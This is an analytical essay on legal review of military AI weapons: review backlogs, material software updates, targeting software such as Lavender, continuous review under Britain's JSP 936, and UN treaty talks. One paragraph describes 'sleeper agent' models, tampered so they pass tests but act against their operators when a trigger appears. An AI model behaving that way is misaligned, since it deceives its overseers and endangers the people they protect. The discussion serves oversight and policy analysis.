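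Review can fall behind even when there is no queue and a reviewer starts on each change as soon as it arrives. If a review takes ten days and the engineers change the software every three days, they release newer versions on days three, six and nine, and the lawyer signs an opinion on software that is three versions old. The commander can use the reviewed version, which may not recognise the enemy's latest disguise, or the newest version, which no lawyer has examined. More staff would help only if they could finish each review sooner. They can share the reading, but if the field trials take a week, they will still wait a week for the results.

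Hegseth's ten-day limit on legal reviews of counter-drone weapons is meant to reduce delay, but ten days is still too long for software that changes every three days. A deadline without extra staff also leaves less time for each review. In the imaginary office, ten reviewers could keep up with six changes a week only by spending a sixth less time on each.

### Why software is harder to review than a shell

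Testers fire a sample of artillery shells and measure how far each lands from the aim point. The lawyer reviewing the shell can rely on those measurements for years because the factory keeps making shells to the same design.

Older military software is more like the shell than like a modern AI model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, contrasts today's models with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote. Those systems have caused fatal accidents, but investigators could work out afterwards which rules had led to them.

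A trained model has no written rule for recognising a tank. Engineers give the model many labelled pictures, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model may have learned the shape of a turret, or it may have learned that tanks tend to appear on churned-up mud. A reviewer cannot tell which by reading the software and has to infer it from the model's test results.

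Performance also changes with the setting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing a podcast interview, gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage and other imagery. Maven's image-recognition model had been trained on pictures dating from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and Maven's users tried to track the movement of refugees there, the model was of little use until the project added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. The users noticed this failure, and they were not choosing targets. In unfamiliar terrain, a model can also give wrong answers with high confidence, and these errors are harder to notice.

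Lawyers can partly deal with this by attaching conditions to their approval. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. But if engineers then retrain the model on winter images, the checklist may forbid using the vehicle in snow, where it now performs well, or allow it on a summer street, where it has become worse.

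Military AI increasingly includes commercial models whose workings the supplier keeps private. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such models may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. They mention Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning software that grew out of Project Maven. One fault they list is a "sleeper agent", a model that somebody has tampered with so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators' intentions when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not cite a case from a military system. Testers could easily miss it in ordinary trials, because they would have to happen to include the trigger.

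According to Buchan, a state that buys a weapon must review it for itself, and may not rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that companies have no matching duty to design products that comply with that law. They complain that Britain's Ministry of Defence has told industry little about what the law requires. One of the ministry's main guides to military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans fear that a company will finish a system before anyone notices a legal problem, leaving the ministry to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

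If testers show a target-recognition model 300 randomly chosen buses and it mistakes none of them for a tank, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate would pass this test only about one time in twenty. But the result holds only for that version of the model and for buses like those in the sample. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to collect data that cover every aspect of a battlefield, where civilians come and go, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one.

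Even good data do not settle the legal question. No treaty specifies whether an error rate of 1 per cent is low enough. Sari and Evans explain that states deliberately wrote many of the rules in general terms to fit the confusion of war. For example, an attacker must give civilians "effective" advance warning where circumstances permit, but the rule does not define "effective". A lawyer with excellent test results still has to judge what they mean for the intended use, and another lawyer may judge differently.

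### Whether every update needs a lawyer

Most updates may not need a legal review, which is the best reply to the claim that review is too slow. Buchan would require a review only after a material change, and he rejects the view of some states and scholars that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their life cycle.

If he is right, the imaginary office may have no backlog. Suppose only one of the six weekly changes is material. Reviewing it takes two reviewer-weeks, and sorting all six adds a little more than one if a reviewer needs a day to decide whether each is material. Ten reviewers can easily do this work. The backlog argument therefore depends heavily on how many changes are material, a figure armed forces do not seem to publish.

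But changes to a trained model are harder to sort than changes to a machine. A lawyer can see from a description that a lighter body does not affect which targets a drone attacks. If engineers have retrained the drone's model on pictures of tanks with tyres, though, the lawyer cannot tell from a description whether the drone will now attack lorries that carry tyres. Retraining can adjust the same internal numbers that the model uses to recognise everything else, so correcting one error may introduce another. Engineers therefore have to test the new version on the old cases as well as the new ones, and the lawyer needs those results before deciding whether the change is material.

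The pace of review therefore depends partly on how quickly testers work. A lawyer may soon be satisfied that the earlier opinion still holds if testers can show within a day that the new version finds the disguised tanks and makes no more mistakes with buses and lorries than the old one. But speeding up the legal office will hardly help if the tests take three weeks.

Some changes will still need a full review, and an army may lose something by waiting for it. For example, engineers might extend the tank-finding weapon to attack people on foot as well. A ten-day review would delay a capability that soldiers want, but this is the sort of change that most needs a lawyer, because the weapon would now have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

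### Whether targeting software is a "means or method of warfare"

Critics who say the rules leave out key software are mainly concerned with decision-support systems used in targeting. Armed forces get from a military goal to a strike through a series of steps called the targeting cycle. *AWS and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the cycle into four phases: planners set overall goals, staff identify targets, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

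An autonomous weapon works in the third phase. Decision-support software can contribute to all four, although SIPRI thinks its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. The software can put a building on a target list before a strike and help assess the damage afterwards. Lawyers who review only the bomb do not examine how the building was put on the list.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that decision-support software merely helps people decide. They conclude from reports of Israeli operations since October 2023 that the software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it may leave people with little meaningful role in decisions the law expects them to make.

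SIPRI says Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons but finds it "less clear" how far it covers decision-support systems. According to SIPRI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that software built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, and that software which influences how forces use their weapons is a method of warfare. On that reading, most targeting software would need a review. States have not yet dealt with the question systematically.

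Buchan reaches a similar result by asking whether equipment directly affects a force's ability to attack. He applies this test to three Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan counts all three as means of warfare because they help the army find enemy forces, and he does not think it matters that people make the final decisions. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate.

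Buchan's distinction between software that needs review and software that doesn't is difficult to maintain. He relies on a formula under which a surveillance system needs review if it processes "information used in the targeting process", but planners use maps in targeting too. A tool that names a target clearly affects an attack more directly than a map does. Software that marks on a map which houses had visitors last night is somewhere in between.

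Klaudia Klonowska proposes a stricter test in *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in a yearbook of humanitarian law. She would require a review of an item only if it meets four conditions:

- it makes humanitarian law harder to apply;
- it is integral to military decision-making;
- it has a significant impact on operations;
- it contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

A program that ranks people as targets meets all four criteria, while one that schedules lorry repairs may significantly affect operations but does little to make the law more difficult to apply.

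According to a post on the ICRC's blog (2022), states have already stretched Article 36 beyond physical weapons. Some now review cyber capabilities that cause harm only indirectly, but not tools that passively collect information. Targeting software can also cause harm indirectly, when its recommendation passes from an analyst to a commander and leads to a strike. The analogy is imperfect because the analyst and commander can refuse to act on the recommendation. The argument for leaving decision-support software out of weapons review depends on them really making the decision. If they do, the software resembles a staff officer's briefing, which nobody reviews under Article 36.

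American practice is close to that position. Buchan notes that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally. Whether software is reviewed then depends largely on whether it is an integral part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system needs to be considered in the missile's review. By that logic, target-recognition software inside a missile is reviewed, but the same software on an analyst's computer may not be, even though the analyst can send the software's recommendations to many units with different weapons.

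Exempting software from review because a human makes the final decision is also hard to justify, since commanders can change how much the human decides. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. SIPRI uses this example to show that the same equipment can be a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, depending on how soldiers set it up. In some experimental programmes, developers have connected decision-support software to fire-control systems so that the software can cue a weapon automatically.

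A system's purpose can also change. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a tool for targeting as its operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and think it should lead to a new review. Rules that require a review when somebody modifies a weapon might not cover it, because users can give software a new purpose without any engineer changing the code. If the tool was never classed as a weapon, there is also no earlier legal opinion to lapse.

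A duty to review decision-support software would need a limit. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such software can help with nearly any task in which people repeatedly make decisions from large amounts of varied data, and much of that work is remote from combat. Sari and Evans suggest looking at what each system does. They think a program that plans supply routes is unlikely to raise questions under the law of armed conflict, while one that nominates targets or stores personal data about prisoners of war almost certainly will. Their approach does not quite match Article 36, at least as Buchan reads it, because a database of prisoners raises serious legal questions but adds nothing to an army's ability to attack.

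These disagreements are mostly about marginal cases. Software that nominates people or buildings for attack would need review under Buchan's test, Klonowska's test and the ICRC's reading. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require legal review of decision-support systems. The legal case for this is strong where the software recommends targets, and much weaker for other decision-support systems.

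Reviewing more kinds of software would make delays worse. If the imaginary office also had to review two targeting programs that each changed once a week, it would receive eight changes a week instead of six, and its backlog would grow by three a week instead of one. Critics who say that review is too slow and also misses key software therefore have an even greater need for a reliable way to sort important changes from trivial ones.

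### What a review of Lavender or Gospel could find

Assaad and Dorsey favour stronger review, but they concede that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36. No rule forbids an army from keeping a list of suspected enemy fighters, and such a list has lawful uses. Assaad and Dorsey attribute the problem to how Israeli forces used the systems, especially the speed and volume of targeting. A reviewer who examined a hundred sample recommendations without time pressure might not notice it.

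Buchan expects more from a review. He argues that the purpose of Where's Daddy? creates a clear risk to civilians, because it directs attacks at people's homes. In his view, the reviewer should therefore warn commanders about excessive civilian harm, require them to estimate the likely harm carefully before every attack, and tell them to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive bomb.

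The same reasoning could apply to volume. If an army buys a program because it produces hundreds of targets a day, producing that many is its expected use, and a reviewer can ask who will check them all. The reviewer could approve the program only with a minimum number of analysts or a maximum number of targets.

Such conditions work only if commanders keep to them. The lawyer who wrote them will probably not be there when the target list grows and a commander has to decide whether analysts may spend ten minutes on each target or one. A weapons review can identify the danger of rushed approval in advance, but commanders and their legal advisers have to prevent it during the operation.

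### The law on each attack

Another reply to the claim about scope is that the law governs every attack, even if no one has reviewed the software behind it. Sari and Evans find overwhelming agreement among states and scholars that the law of armed conflict applies to military AI, whether or not the system is a weapon. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. A commander who acts on a program's recommendation therefore has the same duties towards civilians as any other commander, even if the program needed no weapons review.

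This is right as a matter of law, but it assumes that the commander can judge how reliable the software is. Suppose a program assigns 95 per cent confidence to each target it recommends, but only 80 per cent of its recommendations are right. A commander cannot discover this from a single recommendation. Somebody has to compare hundreds of recommendations with what was really there, and a commander who must approve or reject a strike within minutes has no time to do so. According to SIPRI, the debate on autonomous weapons has largely neglected the question of how far people may rely on AI output in their legal assessments. Commanders can hardly answer that question without knowing how often the program is wrong.

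Testers can measure a targeting program's error rate before it enters service, without settling whether the program is a "means of warfare". For civilians near a target, it probably matters more that the commander knows this rate than that a lawyer calls the test an Article 36 review. But the legal label still affects how easily the check can be dropped. If targeting software is a means of warfare, the parties to Additional Protocol I have a treaty duty to review it. In the United States, which is not a party, such reviews would rest mainly on policy, which the Barrier Removal Board might waive.

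## The case for continuous review

A lawyer now approves a particular version of a weapon, and supporters of continuous review want to change what that approval covers. In the most practical form of continuous review, the lawyer would also approve written limits on how far engineers may change the weapon. Testers would check each new version against those limits, and only a version outside them would go back for full legal review.

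Continuous review is closer to Buchan's position than it sounds. He wants an army to limit new reviews to material changes, which it can do only if somebody keeps checking which changes are material.

McKee and Colclough have made three proposals of this kind for the US Army. Another set is in the Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons, compiled by the lawyers Damian Copeland, Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf. Goussac and Liivoja previewed the document in a 2025 post for the Lieber Institute.

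The work behind the Good Practices began with states' submissions to UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023. In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski report that positions on legal review had hardly developed in those ten years, but they found 18 points worth discussing. Officials, academics and people from industry turned these into 30 possible good practices at a meeting in Sydney in 2023. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) that experts from eight states took part in a second Sydney meeting in April 2024.

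### Lawyers in the design team

The simplest reform is to involve lawyers before a system is ready for approval. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano look to cyber weapons for lessons. They want a state that builds its own AI system to review it during conception, design, development and testing. Goussac and Liivoja point out that armed forces buy some AI more like a service than a product, because the supplier keeps changing it. A legal review at one fixed point in the purchase is poorly suited to such a contract.

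The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), already requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at any relevant stage afterwards.

A lawyer who joins the tank-finding project at the start can ask how the weapon will tell a tank from a bus, and what evidence the engineers will have. The engineers then photograph civilian vehicles during the first trials and record every mistake. If the lawyer first asked these questions at the end, the engineers might have to repeat the trials. The lawyer can also ask for the supplier's test data before anyone signs the contract. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies may have extensive performance data, but that contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it.

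The disadvantage is that a lawyer who has spent a year helping a team may be reluctant to tell them that their weapon is unlawful. An army can reduce this risk by having a different lawyer sign the final opinion, though it then needs two lawyers who understand the system.

### Approving a range of versions

In their Lieber Institute post, McKee and Colclough suggest a single overarching review of a "base system". Legal staff at theatre level (the headquarters for a region such as Europe) would review later modifications. The central office would do the hardest work once, and the theatre staff would answer a much narrower question about each update.

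The usefulness of such an approval depends on its limits. States at the UN talks have agreed in general terms on what a reviewer should look at. Their 2023 consensus report, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, lists a system's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets. JSP 936 is more specific and requires teams to define the conditions a system is designed for, set performance targets for those conditions, and restrict the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function.

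An approval for the tank-finder might therefore allow attacks only on armoured vehicles in open country, within an area the commander has set. It might also require the weapon to find at least nine tanks in ten and to mistake fewer than one in a hundred civilian vehicles of any common type for a tank. Engineers could retrain the model as often as they liked within these limits.

Lawyers already attach conditions to weapons, and Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this practice critical for autonomous ones. Applying the conditions to versions that do not exist yet is new. The lawyer has to predict which future changes will be harmless, and will sometimes be wrong.

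### What counts as a material change

According to Sanders and Cavdarski, experts at the 2023 Sydney meeting called this question one of the main challenges in reviewing autonomous weapons. Existing tests lead to different answers for the tanks with tyres.

The old legal opinion probably still stands under the US Army's test of intended use and anticipated effects. A Belgian officer explained in a discussion reported on the ICRC's blog that Belgium's armed forces review a weapon they already own if a modification, such as an added accessory, changes its function. The retrained weapon would probably not need a new review under that test either, because its function is still to find and destroy tanks.

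The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations written by international experts, separates "significant changes" from "minor changes" that do not affect a tool's operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano suggest the same standard for AI. But the engineers retrained the weapon specifically to change its operational effects, and it now destroys the tanks it previously flew past. If that change is significant, so is almost every update that soldiers request. Vestner and Borgesano concede that the boundary is hard to define in practice.

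Under JSP 936, teams must repeat their ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that its overall risk has changed. This ethical test suits trained models better than the legal one because the answer depends on how the system behaves. If a retrained model finds more tanks without mistaking lorries for tanks more often, the risk to civilians has hardly changed. If it has begun to mark lorries as tanks, the risk has risen even though nobody changed the weapon's purpose. However, nobody can tell which has happened until testing is finished.

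Copeland proposes starting a review from the system's functions, an approach that Goussac and Liivoja recommend. The reviewer asks which functions international law regulates and whether the system can perform them lawfully. Telling military vehicles from civilian ones is a regulated function, unlike saving battery power, so a change to how the system does this deserves attention. This approach also avoids much of the dispute over whether targeting software is a "means or method of warfare", since a program that nominates targets performs a regulated function whether or not it fits that term.

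### What sorting does to the backlog

Sorting software changes by whether they need a full review greatly reduces the workload. Suppose that one change in four needs a full review in the imaginary office with ten reviewers and six changes a week. The office would average one and a half full reviews a week, which at two reviewer-weeks each would take three reviewer-weeks, or 30 per cent of its capacity. If a reviewer also spent a day sorting each of the six changes, the total would rise to 42 per cent. The office could handle 14 changes a week before a backlog formed.

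The result does not depend much on the guess that one change in four needs a full review. With six changes a week, the office could keep up even if seven in ten did.

But sorting does not make a full review any quicker, so continuous review helps much more with a growing queue than with an urgent change that needs a lawyer.

### Lawyers nearer the front

McKee and Colclough also want unit lawyers to conduct the first review. A brigade lawyer could draft an opinion while soldiers were still experimenting with a weapon, and the National Security Law Division would complete the final review after the Army bought it. During named combat operations, lower levels would get more power to approve weapons.

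Buchan doubts whether lawyers in the field know enough. This is a strong objection when soldiers have built a new weapon in a workshop, but a weaker one when they have updated an approved system, because specialists have already written the limits and the local lawyer mainly has to check the test results against them. So the proposal to move first reviews to the units works best combined with the base approval, although McKee and Colclough present the two as separate options.

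Cyber operations provide a precedent. Programmers often have to modify cyber tools, sometimes during hostilities, and Vestner and Borgesano write that a review by the lawyer advising the commander on a particular operation may be enough. They report that Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and the precautions the law requires before an attack. However, programmers usually tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target, so a lawyer who knows the operation knows most of what the tool will do. An army may send the same retrained tank-detection system to 20 brigades, and a lawyer with one brigade can't judge how it will behave where the other 19 use it.

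McKee and Colclough's remaining proposal is a streamlined review board at the National Security Law Division. It would set priorities and fast-track critical cases, using AI to screen incoming requests and ordinary office software such as SharePoint. A lawyer could then see an urgent update on the day it arrived. But the board would add no reviewers, so if there was already a queue, fast-tracking some cases would delay others.

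The risk from the screening software depends on how much the board lets it decide. An error only delays a review if the software just puts requests in order, but if it decides which requests need no lawyer, an error means that nobody reviews a material change. In the imaginary office, about 78 changes a year are material, so software that missed one in ten would let roughly eight through. McKee and Colclough write that the software would "screen and prioritize" requests, which could describe either arrangement.

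### One update, step by step

The tank-finder's update could go through such a process as follows. The figures are invented, and the steps combine British and American rules with McKee and Colclough's proposals.

Soldiers report that the weapon is ignoring tanks with tyres on them and send back its recordings. Engineers add pictures of disguised tanks to the training data and retrain the model. If they use an AI coding tool to rewrite safety-critical code, such as the code that breaks off an attack, Davies's software instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), requires a person to approve the change.

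Retraining can change a model's behaviour without new code, but the instruction also covers the model's performance. For every capability that uses AI, staff must assess the risks of that use and define measurable benchmarks. They must confirm that the system meets these benchmarks before deployment and monitor its performance against them for as long as it operates.

Next, testers run the new version on pictures that the engineers did not use for training. JSP 936 describes a separate team that verifies the model with its own data, and requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. The testers compare their results with the limits in the approval:

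| What the testers check | Within the limits | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks with tyres | The model finds at least 270 of 300 | Engineers retrain it |
| Tanks without tyres | It finds at least as many as the version the lawyer approved | Engineers retrain it |
| Buses, farm vehicles and lorries carrying tyres | It makes no mistakes in 300 pictures of each | Engineers retrain it, or a lawyer considers stricter conditions |
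| Target types, area and manner of use | They have not changed | Lawyers conduct a full weapons review |

Testers could easily overlook the lorries carrying tyres. Nobody had a reason to include them in the original tests, and they matter now only because the model associates tyres with tanks. Someone who knows how the engineers retrained it has to ask which harmless things now look like a target to the model.

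Suppose the model mistakes nine of the 300 lorries for tanks. The engineers add pictures of such lorries to the training data and retrain the model again, and the testers repeat every test. If the commander wants the faulty version immediately, a lawyer has to decide whether stricter conditions, such as using it only where there is no civilian traffic, would make it acceptable.

Once a version passes, a theatre lawyer confirms that its targets and manner of use are unchanged and sends the record to the central division, which can check it later. Soldiers then load the new version, and under JSP 936 the team must monitor both the system's performance and its surroundings. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, soldiers must take it out of use until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. The American instruction requires software to support rollback, so soldiers should be able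 to restore the earlier version.

The review might take a day or two if the pictures are ready and the tests are automated. If someone still has to collect the pictures, it will take as long as that does.

### Small changes that add up

A process that judges each update separately can approve a large change in small steps. Suppose a rule allows each new version to raise the share of civilian lorries mistaken for tanks by up to 0.1 percentage points over the previous version. A weapon that starts with an error rate of 0.5 per cent could reach 2.5 per cent after 20 updates without breaking the rule. At one update every three days, this would take two months.

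Testers can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the lawyer approved, and by enforcing a ceiling that no update may exceed. A gradual change of purpose is harder to prevent. Engineers might extend the tank-finder to armoured cars, then to lorries that tow guns, then to pickup trucks with machine guns. Each target resembles the last, but the final version has to distinguish a fighter's pickup from a farmer's. JSP 936 requires teams to re-examine how people control a system when its context of use changes. That could catch such a shift if somebody notices that the context has changed. An expiry date on the approval would be cruder, but it would work even if nobody noticed.

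Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A model with a 1 per cent error rate will rarely pass the 300-picture test, but if engineers keep submitting versions that are no better, they have a roughly even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts. At one attempt every three days, that takes six weeks. Testers need to record the failures as well as the final pass, and to demand stronger evidence after several failures.

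### Whether fast tests can be good tests

The 300-picture test also rejects good software. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand will fail it about one time in four. A test that uses 1,000 pictures and allows up to four mistakes works better. The good model then nearly always passes, while the model with the 1 per cent error rate passes about three times in a hundred. More data therefore makes review safer and quicker, since engineers spend less time on false alarms.

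But data are scarcest when soldiers most want speed. If the enemy invents a disguise on Monday, engineers may have only 20 pictures of it by Wednesday. They can generate artificial ones, but the ministry warns in JSP 936 that AI may respond to different features of a picture than a person would. A model trained on fake tanks that look right to the tester may therefore learn something useless, and a test that uses similar pictures may not reveal the fault.

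The ministry also warns about constant software releases. Programmers may be working on the next version while testers are still examining an earlier one. Shortcuts then build up in the design, and faults become more likely and more expensive to correct. This is a problem for any armed force that updates weapons every few days, but continuous review makes it easier to keep up that pace.

### Who sets the limits and who applies them

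Limits will protect civilians only if they are tight, but officials who want a weapon in service have reason to prefer loose ones. If an approval says "military vehicles" instead of "tanks", engineers can add pickup trucks as targets without new approval. Drafting the approval therefore matters more than any single later review, because an error in it affects every later version of the weapon.

JSP 936 gives teams some leeway. They may adapt its requirements when they cannot comply, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. How senior an official must approve a project depends on the risk that would remain if all safeguards worked as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards may get approval from too junior an official.

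Local lawyers may also find it hard to refuse a commander they work beside every day, especially one who is losing soldiers. Sanders and Cavdarski found that the independence of reviewers was one of six main themes in states' statements to the UN talks. McKee and Colclough's proposal partly addresses this problem by sending final approval up through the lawyers' own chain, not the commander's. But it would also give lower levels more power during combat operations, when the pressure on local lawyers is greatest. A central office that confirms an approval after a strike can't undo that strike, though it can correct later ones. Still, if it rechecked even one local approval in ten, it could find out whether standards were slipping.

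In a fast war, the alternative to local review may be no review at all. If the central office takes two weeks and the enemy changes its disguise every few days, soldiers may well modify their weapons without asking. An imperfect check by a lawyer who is present is better than that. Replacing a working central review with a local one is much harder to justify when there is time for both.

### What states have tried

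Several of these mechanisms already exist in some form. Germany reviews cyber tools during operational planning, and Belgium and the United States review weapons again after certain modifications. Britain has the most detailed published rules on checking military AI throughout its life. McKee and Colclough's screening software and fast-track board are still proposals for the US Army.

JSP 936 covers nearly all British defence projects that use AI, including the decision-support systems that weapons reviews may miss. The ministry bases it on five ethical principles:

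- *Human-centricity*: teams assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- *Responsibility*: identified people answer for the system, and it is clear how they control it.
- *Understanding*: the people who work with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation*: those in charge act to reduce unintended bias and harm, including after the system changes.
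- *Reliability*: the team can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

The principles overlap heavily with the Pentagon's 2020 list. Neither list specifies an error rate, and the ministry expects teams to balance the principles differently for each use. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance. Projects with critical ethical risks need that official's approval or, in exceptional cases, a minister's. The directive has only three paragraphs on law, so it supplements a weapons review but cannot replace one.

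It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. In a cover note of November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools it depends on were unfinished. Urgent purchases were another difficulty, and the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) mention that its process for urgent needs might have to change for AI. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) has since summarised progress as seen by the new senior officers, but this is the ministry's own account.

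The American instruction took effect only on 8 September 2026, so there has been little time for results. It excludes software that the Pentagon funds as research or prototypes until it enters acquisition or operational use. Earlier practice was discouraging, since some officials in the congressional audit of Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

Evidence about legal reviews is even thinner. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty rule, found no evidence that states reopened reviews after fielding a weapon, and little that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. The group wanted new international rules, and its finding is ten years old. Secrecy could also explain part of this finding, since a state that rejected a weapon would have little reason to announce it.

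States have begun to share more about their review procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices in Geneva in March 2025, at the third meeting in a series that began in Sydney. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment* describes a meeting in Kyiv on 15 April 2026, where the ICRC brought together lawyers, soldiers and engineers to discuss how to review weapons that many different groups develop and modify. These meetings help states copy each other's methods. To learn whether the methods work, states would also have to share how many updates they sent back, how long each check took, and how many faults emerged only after fielding.

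## The case for limits set outside the armed forces

Continuous review would still leave armed forces judging their own weapons. The lawyer who drafts the limits, the testers who apply them and the commander who wants the weapon all work for one defence ministry, and the minister can loosen the rules for all of them. People who favour outside limits expect ministers to do this whenever they fear that a rival is ahead. They want some limits set in advance by states in a treaty, a legislature in a statute or a company in its terms for supplying AI.

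Some outside limits would also reduce the need for review. If a treaty banned weapons that choose people as targets, the ban would apply to every version of a weapon's software, so lawyers would not have to study each new version to know that soldiers may not use the weapon to hunt infantry.

### What the Red Cross proposes

A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the development and use of all others, Anews reported. In its 2021 position, the committee suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long and how widely a weapon operates, and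 keeping it away from civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

Under these rules, an army could keep its tank-finding weapon because tanks are military by nature, but could use it only for limited periods and away from civilian traffic. Engineers could not adapt it to target people on foot at all. In an ordinary weapons review, a lawyer might approve that change if tests showed that the model could tell soldiers from civilians.

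The ban on unpredictable weapons would not reduce reviewers' work, because somebody would still have to decide whether a trained model was predictable enough, and the answer could change every time engineers retrained it. Testers who show the tank-finder 300 buses are gathering evidence for that decision. If testing cannot keep up with the software, nobody can apply the ban properly, and an army under pressure could simply declare its weapon predictable.

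### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent, because states adopted it in 1995, before armies were widely using such lasers. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

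The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal force. Their 2023 report had listed what a weapons review should examine. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

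The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly resolution, which a committee had approved the month before.

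States that refused binding rules in November can refuse them again in 2028. The 2021 review conference ended in much the same way. Russia and the United States resisted binding limits, and the parties sent the subject back to experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Campaigners wanted willing states to make an agreement elsewhere and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that had largely worked for anti-personnel mines. The 163 votes suggest that enough states might join. But such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and their restraint would matter more than that of most of the states in favour.

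The talks also concern only weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Lavender and Gospel recommend targets to people, so even a strict treaty would probably not apply to them.

States have agreed to broader measures when those measures are not binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. It calls on states to take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law, and to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and be less prone to automation bias. But a government that skips the reviews or training breaks no law by ignoring the declaration, and no one inspects for compliance.

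### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose binding rules can argue that the law already forbids what a treaty ought to forbid. The rules that protect civilians apply to attacks with any weapon, so a weapon that nobody could use within those rules is already unlawful. On this view, a new ban would add little protection against such weapons and might outlaw others that could be used lawfully. In 2021 the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour.

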